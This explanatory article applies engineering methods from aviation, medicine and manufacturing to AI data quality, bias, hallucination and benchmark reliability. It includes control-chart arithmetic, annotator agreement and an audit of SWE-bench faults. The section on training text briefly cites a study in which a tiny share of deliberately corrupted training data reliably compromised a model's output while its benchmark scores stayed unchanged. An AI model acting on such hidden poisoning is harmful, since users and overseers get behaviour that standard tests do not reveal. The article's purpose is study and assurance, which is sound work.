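# Engineering practices from aviation, medicine and manufacturing applied to AI: data quality, bias, hallucination and safety

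## The four problems, and what established engineering fields offer

Aviation, medicine and manufacturing have long-established methods for protecting people from bad materials, unreliable instruments and dangerous designs. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to borrow these methods to address four problems: the quality of the data that go into an AI product, bias in how the product treats different groups of people, false statements presented as fact (hallucination), and the safety of the whole system in which the product works. Each problem has its own research literature, but a fault in one area can lead to a fault in another.

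In an invented example, an electricity supplier uses an AI tool to draft replies to customers' letters, and a clerk checks each draft before it goes out. The tool combines a language model, which generates text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing, with a search function that gives the model the company's policy pages. Under one policy, the supplier will not cut off registered households that run medical equipment, even if they have an unpaid bill. Registration used to last two years and now lasts one, but staff corrected the English page and forgot its Portuguese translation.

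Data quality is the degree to which data are accurate, complete, consistent, current and representative enough for a stated use. The definition includes the use because the same data can suit one purpose and not another. The Portuguese page is out of date and contradicts the English one, but it would be excellent data for a history of the supplier's policies.

A customer now writes in Portuguese to ask when her registration expires. The tool finds the Portuguese page and drafts a letter that repeats the wrong year given there. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in its source, so the letter contains one even though the year has a source. Definitions differ on this point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and notes that a common alternative definition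 covers only output without grounding in the training data or the prompt. The wrong year would not count as a hallucination under that alternative. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) rejects the word altogether because it likens software to a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks.

Customers who write in English get the right date. Bias is a systematic difference in a system's errors or outcomes between groups of people, and the supplier now has one, though nobody intended it. Correcting the page may not remove all of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, current systems tend to perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. (Statisticians use "bias" for a consistent measurement error, such as a scale that always reads two grams heavy; "statistical bias" is the clearer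 name for that.)

The clerk cannot read Portuguese, but sees a fluent draft with a policy page attached and approves it. Months later, the registration lapses without the customer noticing. A hazard is a state of a system that, under some conditions, leads to harm. Here the hazard is that a household that depends on a ventilator believes it is protected but is no longer on the supplier's list, so a missed payment is enough to cause harm.

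Each step in this chain worked. The search function found the page that best matched the letter, the model accurately reproduced the rule on that page, and the clerk followed the office procedure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes the same pattern in equipment maintenance, where an assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician acts on it. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), safety science has long studied accidents like these, in which every component met its specification.

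Two real incidents show parts of the chain. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The firm's early explanation, as Shaw paraphrases it, was that it had validated its code months before and had only released data. In the second incident, which Kroll and colleagues discuss, poor data quality led to bias in a US healthcare model. Its developers wanted to find the sickest patients and used the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for sickness. Cost was therefore the label, meaning the answer attached to each training or test example. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The data would have been unsuitable for this use even if every cost figure had been correct.

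### How developers train, test and deploy a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI development into six stages. First, developers collect and clean text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, which is a very large set of connected numerical units. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the network's errors. These strengths, called weights, hold everything the model has learned. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using worked examples and rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. In system integration, they add an interface, filters, search and other software. The last two stages are deployment and continued monitoring and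 updating.

A model is only one part of an AI system. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with other software. The electricity supplier most likely rents its model from another company, so it can correct its own policy pages and train its own clerks, but it cannot see the data the model was trained on. That data may also be out of date. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems*, a 2026 synthesis of earlier reviews, describes successive delays from data collection to training to use, each of which makes the data older.

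Clean data alone would not stop hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove this by relating the task of generating valid statements to the task of classifying statements as valid or not. Any language model can be used as a classifier by counting a statement as valid whenever the model assigns it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate, less correction terms that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so classification errors are unavoidable when the training data do not settle them. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Errors in the data can raise the rate further.

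This bound would not apply to a model that always answered "I don't know", and post-training could in principle encourage models to give that answer more often. But the usual benchmarks discourage it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to measure and compare models. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, which is better than the zero for not answering. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the leading benchmarks, and expect little from adding more hallucination tests alongside them.

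Benchmarks have data-quality problems too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated customer-service benchmark with 50 airline tasks, but kept only 26 because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. If the answer key is wrong, a system that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident. Even a sound benchmark may not match the work a system is later used for. Distribution shift is a change between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it meets in use. For example, the supplier may test its tool on letters from a quiet month, but the tool then has to handle letters sent after a storm has cut off half the county.

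### What the established fields share

Aviation, medicine and manufacturing are dynamic fields because their products, operating conditions and knowledge keep changing while the products are in use. Airlines fly old airframes with new software, and doctors prescribe drugs to patients unlike those in the trials. Shaw retells a small case from semiconductor manufacturing, where an engineer changed the data his measuring component collected because the process had changed. Users complained because they had come to depend on data he had meant to keep internal. The Boeing 737 MAX-8 is a much more serious case. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the new airliner. The system differed in key ways in the airliner, pilots were not told, and fatal accidents followed.

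Engineering fields that change over time use a common set of tools to manage that change. A written specification states what a product must do and under what conditions. A validated measurement comes from an instrument that engineers have already checked. A tolerance sets how far a result may deviate from its target. In hazard analysis, engineers look for dangerous states before release so that designers can remove or control them. Redundancy provides a second way to do the same job, such as radar and lidar in a car that also has cameras. Independent approval means that someone other than the designer decides whether to release the product. After an accident, investigators look for the causes, and their findings lead to new rules.

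Tolerance applies to safety as well as to dimensions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of the frequency and severity of harm, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level society accepts in that setting. The American regulator's target for civil aircraft, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

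None of these tools is foolproof, even in its own field. Shaw repeats an old example of a computer-controlled chemical reactor whose requirement read, "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were". The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the software's settings. When a fault occurred, the software left open a valve that had just opened to let in more catalyst, and the reactor overheated.

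### Where a trained model differs from an engineered part

Gorbunova, in *Why Generative AI Fails*, compares fact-checking to fault sensors, groups of models to redundancy, and retraining to scheduled maintenance. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, applies the "bathtub curve" to AI, in which failures are frequent in a new product, rare during its useful life and frequent again as it wears out. But mechanical parts have clear functions and known failure rates, whereas software failures, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out, are systematic. They result from the design, so counting random breakdowns will not reveal them. Trained models differ from mechanical parts in five further ways.

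Most of a model's behaviour has no written specification. The supplier can require that a letter give the correct registration term, but it cannot list every question a customer might ask and the right reply to each. The National Academies committee concluded that existing safeguards against systematic software faults do not generally suit technologies that are "not specification driven". Ordinary software differs only in degree, however. Shaw argues that real specifications are incomplete and keep changing, and she would rather record each important property with its value, the confidence that value deserves and its source. An entry for the letter tool might read "correct registration term, 97% of drafts, medium confidence, March test".

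A model's behaviour also comes from data. When a bracket cracks, an engineer can examine the drawing, the steel and the machine that cut it. A model's errors come from millions or billions of weights, which nobody can yet inspect for gaps in what the training covered. The National Academies committee compared a 5% error rate, excellent on the ImageNet photograph benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems achieve, and judged that statistical learning alone could hardly close the gap. The comparison is rough, since one misread photograph need not make a subsystem fail, but a better model alone will not close a gap that large.

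Outputs vary between runs. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. Rabanser and colleagues measured this variation in 15 models by running every task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off wherever the model allowed it. Their consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 when a model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give only 0.36. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, though the newest models had far fewer violations overall. The experiment covered two benchmarks, and a language model graded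 the violations, so the ranking of faults is more reliable than the exact rates.

All users of a model rely on the same weights, so a fault in them reaches everyone at once, whereas machined bolts can each have separate flaws. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. If the supplier bought a second tool to check the first, and both ran on one vendor's model, the second tool could miss the errors it was meant to catch.

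Finally, model versions change within weeks or months. The 15 models in the study by Rabanser and colleagues came from three developers and appeared between early 2024 and mid-2026. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its document collection or its tools change, and that operators must then retest whatever the change affects. The bathtub curve is also misleading here because model weights do not wear out. Performance can decline because the world has changed, or change suddenly because the vendor has replaced the model, and a maintenance schedule based on wear cannot predict either event.

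### Four questions for a borrowed practice

Researchers dispute whether such practices transfer to AI at all, and the answer may well differ by practice. Four questions help to judge each case.

Engineering practices depend on assumptions that AI may not meet. Redundancy, for instance, depends on duplicate parts failing for different reasons. Two letter tools built on the same model do not meet this condition, but a tool paired with a clerk who reads Portuguese comes closer.

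A count of completed checklists does not measure how much harm was prevented, and a count of failures means little without the amount of use behind it. Ten wrong letters would be alarming in a hundred but much less so in a million. Pan and colleagues complain that AI incident reports seldom state the amount of use, and they decline to calculate rates from them.

Shaw wants a field guide to assurance techniques that lists the information and skill each one requires, its cost, its coverage and the confidence it yields. She says software engineers have no such consistent descriptions to help them choose. Cost already affects which techniques developers use. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) report that developers rarely use established hazard analysis methods for products with machine learning, which they attribute to the methods' dependence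 on scarce experts and hours of labour. The letter tool raises the same problem on a small scale, since a clerk who checks every draft against the current policy page, in the right language, may need nearly as long as it would take to write the letter.

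## Control charts and gauge studies from manufacturing, applied to data and benchmarks

Factories usually measure a sample of bolts from each batch rather than every bolt, and two methods help them interpret the results. A control chart separates ordinary variation between batches from a change worth investigating. A gauge study shows how much of the variation comes from the measuring instrument or the inspector rather than the product.

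Walter Shewhart drew the first control chart in 1924 for an AT&T factory, according to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025). The chart is based on a distinction between common and special causes of variation. Common causes, such as slight differences in the steel used to make bolts, are always present in a process. A special cause is a particular event, such as a chipped cutting tool, that engineers can find and remove. Readjusting the machine after every slightly long bolt only adds variation, while ignoring a chipped tool lets bad bolts through. Operators should therefore adjust the process only when there is evidence of a special cause.

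A control chart plots a repeated measurement in time order. A centre line marks the usual average, with limits typically three standard deviations (three "sigma") on either side. Operators attribute points inside the limits to common causes and look for a special cause when a point falls outside. Chang and Ghafariasl prefer the name "statistical process monitoring" to the traditional "statistical process control", because the chart does not correct faults and the operator still has to find them.

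### A control chart for label errors

Suppose a company pays annotators to sort customers' letters by subject, and trains a model on their labels. A reviewer rechecks 500 randomly chosen labels from each batch, and in past batches has found errors in 4% of them. The sample's error rate would vary by chance even if the annotators' true error rate never changed. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.04 × 0.96/500), or about 0.88 percentage points. Three standard deviations either side of 4% give limits of about 1.4% and 6.6%.

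A batch with 31 errors (6.2%) therefore passes, although it has about 50% more errors than usual. A batch with 37 errors (7.4%) is above the limit, so the company stops it and looks for a cause, perhaps a group of new annotators or a confusing new category. A batch with five errors (1%) also needs checking, since the reviewer may have stopped reading carefully.

If the measurements follow a bell curve, three-sigma limits give a false alarm about once in 370 checks. That is tolerable for one machine, but a company may monitor 1,000 features (measured properties, such as the length of a letter) of the data entering an AI system. It can expect two or three false alarms in each round of checks, or nearly 1,000 a year if it checks daily. Four-sigma limits would cut this to about one false alarm in 16 rounds, but they would also raise the upper limit for label errors to 7.5%, so the bad batch at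 7.4% would go undetected.

Three-sigma limits are also slow to reveal small, lasting changes. If the annotators' true error rate rose from 4% to 5%, the company would wait more than 20 batches on average for a point above the limit. Looking for patterns inside the limits can reveal such changes sooner. For example, one of the Western Electric rules of 1958, which Chang and Ghafariasl list, signals a change when eight consecutive points fall on one side of the centre line. However, each added rule increases the number of false alarms.

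Another remedy is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations. For upward changes, the running total after each batch is

S = max(0, previous S + x − μ − k)

where x is the new error rate, μ is the usual rate and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm follows when S exceeds a threshold h. A second total does the same for downward changes. With the common settings of half a standard deviation for k and four for h, the company would detect the rise to 5% after about seven batches on average. It would also get a false alarm about once in 170 batches, roughly twice as often as with the simpler chart.

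All these charts need a stable history. Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 observations as the usual guideline for setting one up. At one observation a day, that takes more than three months, by which time a vendor may have replaced the model. The basic charts also assume that successive observations are independent. Letters that arrive after a storm are not independent, because most concern the same power cut. Engineers can either keep one observation in ten, which slows detection, or chart the difference between each observation and a forecast.

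### Gauge studies and annotator agreement

In the label example the reviewer is the measuring instrument, and a careless reviewer would distort the chart as much as careless annotators would. In a typical gauge study, three inspectors each measure the same ten shafts twice, without seeing the earlier readings. Differences between one inspector's two readings of a shaft show poor repeatability. Consistent differences between inspectors show poor reproducibility. Statisticians then split the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) into three parts:

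total variance = variance between shafts + repeatability variance + reproducibility variance

If the last two parts make up 40% of the total, the factory may reject good shafts because of who measured them. Readings can be wrong even when this share is small, because a calliper that always reads slightly high is still repeatable. Engineers therefore also check the calliper against a reference piece of known size.

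For labels, the counterpart is to have two annotators label the same items independently and compare the results. Raw agreement can mislead when one class is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators sort 100 letters into "routine" and "urgent", each marks 90 as routine, and they agree on 90 letters. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of letters. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

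κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The low value reflects a real problem, because each annotator marked ten letters as urgent but they agreed on only five, and the company most needs to find the urgent letters. If half the letters had been urgent, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa values from datasets with different class balances are therefore hard to compare, so a dataset's users also need the raw counts.

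The analogy with shafts is limited because a shaft has one diameter at a given point, while a letter can be a borderline case. Annotators may then disagree without either making a mistake. They can also agree and both be wrong if they follow the same wrong instruction, which is a common-cause failure. Companies can guard against this with reference items whose answers an expert panel has settled, much as engineers use a reference piece.

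### Benchmarks as measuring instruments

A benchmark measures models as a calliper measures shafts, and some of the variation in its scores comes from the benchmark itself. Rabanser and colleagues found that scores vary from run to run. Scores also depend on which tasks the benchmark contains. On 500 tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, even with a flawless answer key. Adding tasks would reduce that error but would not correct wrong answers in the key.

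In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, then had people check them. The researchers found errors in all ten and showed that enough errors could change which of two models ranked higher.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, has a more complicated answer key. Each task describes a bug in an open-source Python program. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 from an older one with known flaws. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

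OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this review missed many faults. The new audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for work that the description did not request. One such description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair of three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

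The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. The audit provides little evidence about the opposite error, tests that accept a wrong repair, because problems with such tests would tend to look solved and be left out of the sample.

Faulty tasks matter more as models improve. Suppose that no model can pass those 82 problems fairly. A model that scores 50% fails 250 tasks, about a third of them faulty. A model that scores 80% fails 100, of which 82 are faulty. The best published scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the benchmark had little left to measure. Like a crude gauge, it could still separate good models from bad ones but was of little use for comparing two very good ones.

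OpenAI also found that some of the answers had been in the models' training data. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned a detail from the program's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gauge studies have no method for this fault, because a manufactured part's size does not change when the gauge's design is published.

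OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The announcement described a contamination check on the replacement but no comparable review of its tests. Later in 2026 OpenAI audited those tests and found faults that broke about 30% of the 731 public tasks, according to a news summary, NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now marks the older benchmark "Flawed", and the research organisation runs only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own computers. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI also published a corrected version of its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, to deal with errors in 42% of them.

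Factories recheck their gauges on a schedule, but benchmark developers mostly find errors when scores stop rising or a model fails in a suspicious way. By then, other companies have already used the uncorrected scores to compare products.

### Control charts for medical images

A label chart requires the correct answers, which may arrive months late or never once an AI tool is in use, so hospitals have a reason to chart the incoming data as well. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes an earlier proposal by Feng and colleagues to look for special causes in a model's inputs, in the outcomes it predicts and in the relationship between the two.

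Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, tested the idea on images. Most of the team worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. An image has thousands of pixels, so to get a single number to plot, they trained a neural network to reduce each image to a list of features and calculated how closely that list matched the average list for the training images. They set the control limits using the mean and standard deviation of this similarity across the training images.

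Three-sigma limits on individual images caught 98.0% of the CT scans taken from the wrong viewing angle and 98.4% of the images that were not chest X-rays. Limits based on adult chest X-rays also caught 85.4% of children's chest X-rays.

False alarms were more common than the theory of three-sigma limits predicts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that about 15% of correct CT images fell outside the limits. The theoretical rate is 0.27% for a bell curve with a constant mean and spread, so at least one of those conditions did not hold. If one in every hundred of a hospital's images were wrong, staff would examine about 15 correct images for each wrong one they found.

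The choice of features mattered even more. The same limits caught only 1.4% of the wrong-angle CT scans when the features came from a network trained without labels. Simple measures such as average brightness also failed to separate chest X-rays from other images.

Zamzmi and colleagues then simulated 60 days at a clinic that received 100 images a day. In the CT test, the share of wrong-angle images was at most 1% in the first month and between 3% and 5% in the second. A three-sigma chart of the daily averages gave one alarm, on day 37, and then returned to normal, because the 95 or more correct images hid the few wrong ones. A CUSUM chart detected the change in two to four days, depending on the allowance k, with no false alarms. In the chest X-ray test, it took one or two days. When the new images were children's X-rays, the CUSUM chart detected the change quickly but had already given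 several false alarms. The researchers attributed the false alarms to the children's wide age range, since a 17-year-old's chest looks much like an adult's.

These results are good, but the test was easy because the team chose the type of change and made it sudden, and the CT network had trained on examples of the wrong viewing angle. The charts also measured only the images, so they could flag unusual images that a hospital's AI tool reads correctly, or miss a change in how a disease is treated if the images look familiar.

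A later study came closer to hospital practice. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, installed a monitoring platform at two National Health Service trusts, which run public hospitals in the United Kingdom. They ran two commercial AI tools on 898 old chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, work for the company that makes the platform.

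At the first trust, the platform marked 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual, and 90% of those had a real image quality problem, most often a badly positioned patient. The researchers had set the threshold so that slightly under a tenth of the images would exceed it in any case, so the count of 78 is not evidence of a change in the data. The high share of real problems is more useful, because staff could have retaken some of those X-rays.

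The platform also kept CUSUM charts for each finding that the AI tools could report, adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Most were stable, but four gave alarms. Some of these alarms may be due to chance, because the researchers set the limits to give each chart about a 5% chance of a false alarm and did not correct for the number of charts. Nobody can run the same analysis for the second trust, because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days.

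Luis and colleagues charted how often four readers at each trust accepted the AI tools' reports over ten sessions. Acceptance stayed level at the first trust. At the second it rose from about 70%, although no individual reader crossed a control limit. The readers may have learned when a tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it. The researchers could not tell which because they did not have the right answers. An annotator agreement score has the same weakness.

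All of this work used old images, and nobody acted on the alarms. The paper cites monitoring in live use at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs. It describes daily, weekly and annual checks with automatic alerts in the Mayo Clinic's system, but does not mention control charts. No one has yet tested whether the charts would prevent harm to patients.

### Training text from the web

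Pre-training data are much harder to control than a batch of labels or a stream of X-rays, because nobody can read them all and researchers do not agree on what a defect is. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no consensus definition of data quality for language models. Most studies use the term to mean correctness or cleanness, some include diversity, and others measure diversity separately. Dong, Sahri and Palpanas (2024), in *Data Quality Awareness*, use the older idea of "fitness for use", under which the same property can mean different things for different types of data. Completeness, for example, means having no empty cells in a table but may mean clarity in an image. This definition is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model because its uses are open-ended.

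Manufacturers and model developers also differ in how they can respond to an alarm. Dong and colleagues distinguish between correcting the data and redesigning the process that produces them. Shewhart's method depends on redesign. When the engineer replaces the chipped tool, the next bolts are good. A model developer can retrain its annotators but not the millions of people who write web pages, so for most pre-training text, it can only correct or discard what it collects.

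Sampling still works for common defects. If reviewers read 500 randomly chosen documents and find that 4% are garbled, the true share is probably within 1.7 percentage points of that, whether the collection holds a million documents or a trillion. Duplicated text is common enough to measure this way, though reviewers must compare the sampled documents with the rest of the collection to find it. Wu cites estimates that 3–14% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in datasets such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, belong to text that appears in nearly identical form in several documents.

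A small random sample will usually miss rare defects. Wu also cites a study in which deliberately corrupted material made up only 0.001% of the training data, yet reliably compromised a model's output without lowering its standard benchmark scores. If one document in 100,000 were corrupted, a random sample of 500 would have about a 0.5% chance of including one. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 documents for a 95% chance of encountering one, and they would then have to recognise it as corrupted.

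Developers therefore rely on automated filters. One project, described below, filtered pairs of English and German sentences. Software first removed near-duplicates by comparing short numerical fingerprints of the sentences. It then removed sentences whose language it could not identify with a score of at least 0.8, and finally removed very long ones. About 101 million pairs remained. Each filter is a gauge that can reject good text or keep bad text, so developers need to sample both what it rejects and what it keeps. A language filter might reject more good text in one dialect than in another.

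### A scaling law with a term for data quality

Cleaning costs money that a developer could spend on more data or a larger model. Developers plan such spending with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size and the amount of training data. The usual formulas treat all data as equally good. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, the project that used those filters, added a quality term Q:

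L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Researchers estimate A, B, E and the three exponents from experiments. Q measures data quality. It is 1 for clean data and falls as quality falls; for example, it is 0.9 if 10% of the data are corrupted. A larger γ means poor data quality increases the loss more.

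The researchers ran 63 training runs for each of two tasks, English-to-German translation and next-word prediction. For each task, they tested three amounts of data at seven levels of quality, from 1.0 down to 0.5, and repeated every combination three times. They lowered the quality by damaging a chosen share of the samples. In each damaged sample, they blanked out half the tokens for translation and replaced half with random ones for next-word prediction. The formula fitted well, with γ at about 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for next-word prediction.

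Subramanyam and colleagues take these low exponents to mean that models tolerate moderate corruption, because the useful amount of data shrinks more slowly than its quality. Their figures support this for translation but not for next-word prediction. According to the formula, a developer can make up for lower quality by multiplying the amount of data by Q^(−γ/β). For next-word prediction, β is also about 0.40, so the exponent is about −1, and a developer whose data fell to Q = 0.5 would need twice as much. This means the damaged samples added almost nothing, although half their tokens were intact. For translation, where β is 0.25, the developer would need about 1.6 times as much.

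Lower data quality has less effect on the loss itself when data are plentiful. By the fitted formula, a fall in Q from 1 to 0.5 raises the next-word loss by about 0.31 with 100 million tokens, but by only about 0.05 with 10 billion. This result applies to random damage, which tends to average out. The experiments did not include repeated errors that don't average out, such as a false claim copied across thousands of web pages. They also used one small model for each task, so they did not test how quality trades off against model size. And the researchers knew Q exactly because they had damaged the data themselves, whereas a developer with real web text would first have to decide what counts as corrupted.

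Computer code is a better case in this respect because some of its defects are clearly defined. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and identified 12 recurring links between faults in training data and faults in the code that models write. In its example, training code calls `urllib2`, a library that current Python no longer includes, and a model writes the same obsolete call in a program for a different task. However, few of the studies changed one property of the data while keeping the model and its settings the same. Many developers also do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot trace a faulty line back to its source.

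## Component datasheets from electronics, applied to datasets

A company that builds circuit boards buys most of its parts from other manufacturers without seeing them made. It chooses parts by their datasheets, which give operating limits, test results and recommended uses. The datasheet for a capacitor, which stores electric charge, might give a capacitance of 10 microfarads, a tolerance of 10% either way, a maximum of 16 volts and a temperature range of −55 to 85 °C. It may also include graphs of how the part behaves within those limits. Many small ceramic capacitors lose much of their capacitance as the voltage rises, so a designer who reads only the capacitance figure may choose the wrong part.

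The buyer can also test a delivery against the datasheet. Suppose the company measures 80 capacitors from each delivery and rejects the whole delivery if three or more fall outside the tolerance. A delivery with 1% faulty parts passes about 95% of the time, but one with 10% passes only about 1% of the time. The supplier can't easily dispute the result, because bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission publish standard tests for components.

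### Seven groups of questions

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar document for every dataset, an idea they first circulated in 2018. Like a component, a dataset goes into systems that its creators do not control, and a flaw in it can affect the whole system. The datasheet's questions follow the life of a dataset, and the table shows how the creators of an invented speech dataset might answer them.

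| Group | What the creators explain | Answers for the speech dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset and who paid for it | To train dictation software for offices; a software company paid |
| Composition | What it contains, which groups of people appear in it and what errors it has | 400 hours of English from 1,200 speakers, 24 of them (2%) over 65; about 1% of transcribed words are wrong |
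| Collection | How, when and from whom they obtained the data, and whether people consented | Volunteers read prepared sentences into headsets during 2024 and signed consent forms |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed and whether they kept the originals | Staff removed silences and noisy recordings; the company keeps the originals |
| Uses | What the dataset suits and what it does not | Suits dictation in quiet rooms; do not use for older speakers without further tests |
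| Distribution | Who can have it and on what terms | Free to download, including for commercial use |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors and how users hear about changes | A named contact; yearly corrections, announced by email |

Suppose the electricity supplier from the earlier example wants software to transcribe customers' calls, and a developer trains it on this dataset without reading the datasheet. The software gets 5% of words wrong for younger speakers and 30% for people over 65. The developer tests it on recordings held back from the same dataset, where only 2% of the speech comes from older people, and measures an error rate of 5.5%. But people over 65 make half the calls about medical equipment, and the software gets 17.5% of words wrong across all calls on that subject. A developer who had read the datasheet would have known to collect more recordings of older people, or at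 least to test on them separately.

Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, since it is much easier to recruit older speakers then than after the project has ended. They oppose filling in the answers automatically because answering is meant to make creators reflect. In trials at two large technology companies, product teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so the researchers moved them into the sections on each stage of the work. On lawyers' advice, they replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual questions.

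### How often creators fill them in

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, offers a template called a dataset card, with five main sections. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. About 42% had no card and 27% had an empty one. The remaining 30.9% had a card with some content and accounted for 95.0% of all downloads. Within this group, creators had filled in all five sections for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets but only 7.9% of those with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, but the creators of popular datasets also have more reason to write it.

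The section on considerations for use, which covers social impact, biases and other limitations, made up only 2.1% of the text in the 100 most popular cards. Such a section can be very useful; one card that Yang and colleagues quote warns that women are fewer than half the speakers in most of the dataset's languages. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports similar gaps in 321 dataset cards, where 68% of description sections had at least partial content, compared with 17% of sections on dataset creation and 9% of those on considerations for use. Both studies looked at whether a section had content, which does not show that the content was true.

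Companies that train large models disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, with one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4%, and the companies could then challenge their scores. The average was about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because 55 of the items were new and several others had become stricter.

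Companies scored an average of 31% on the twelve items about how they acquired their data. On the five items about the data's properties, such as size and mix of languages, they averaged 15%, and eight companies scored zero. Across both groups, IBM received all 17 points and OpenAI received one. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, although such overlap was one reason OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could get full marks even if its data were poor.

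### Training-data summaries required by law

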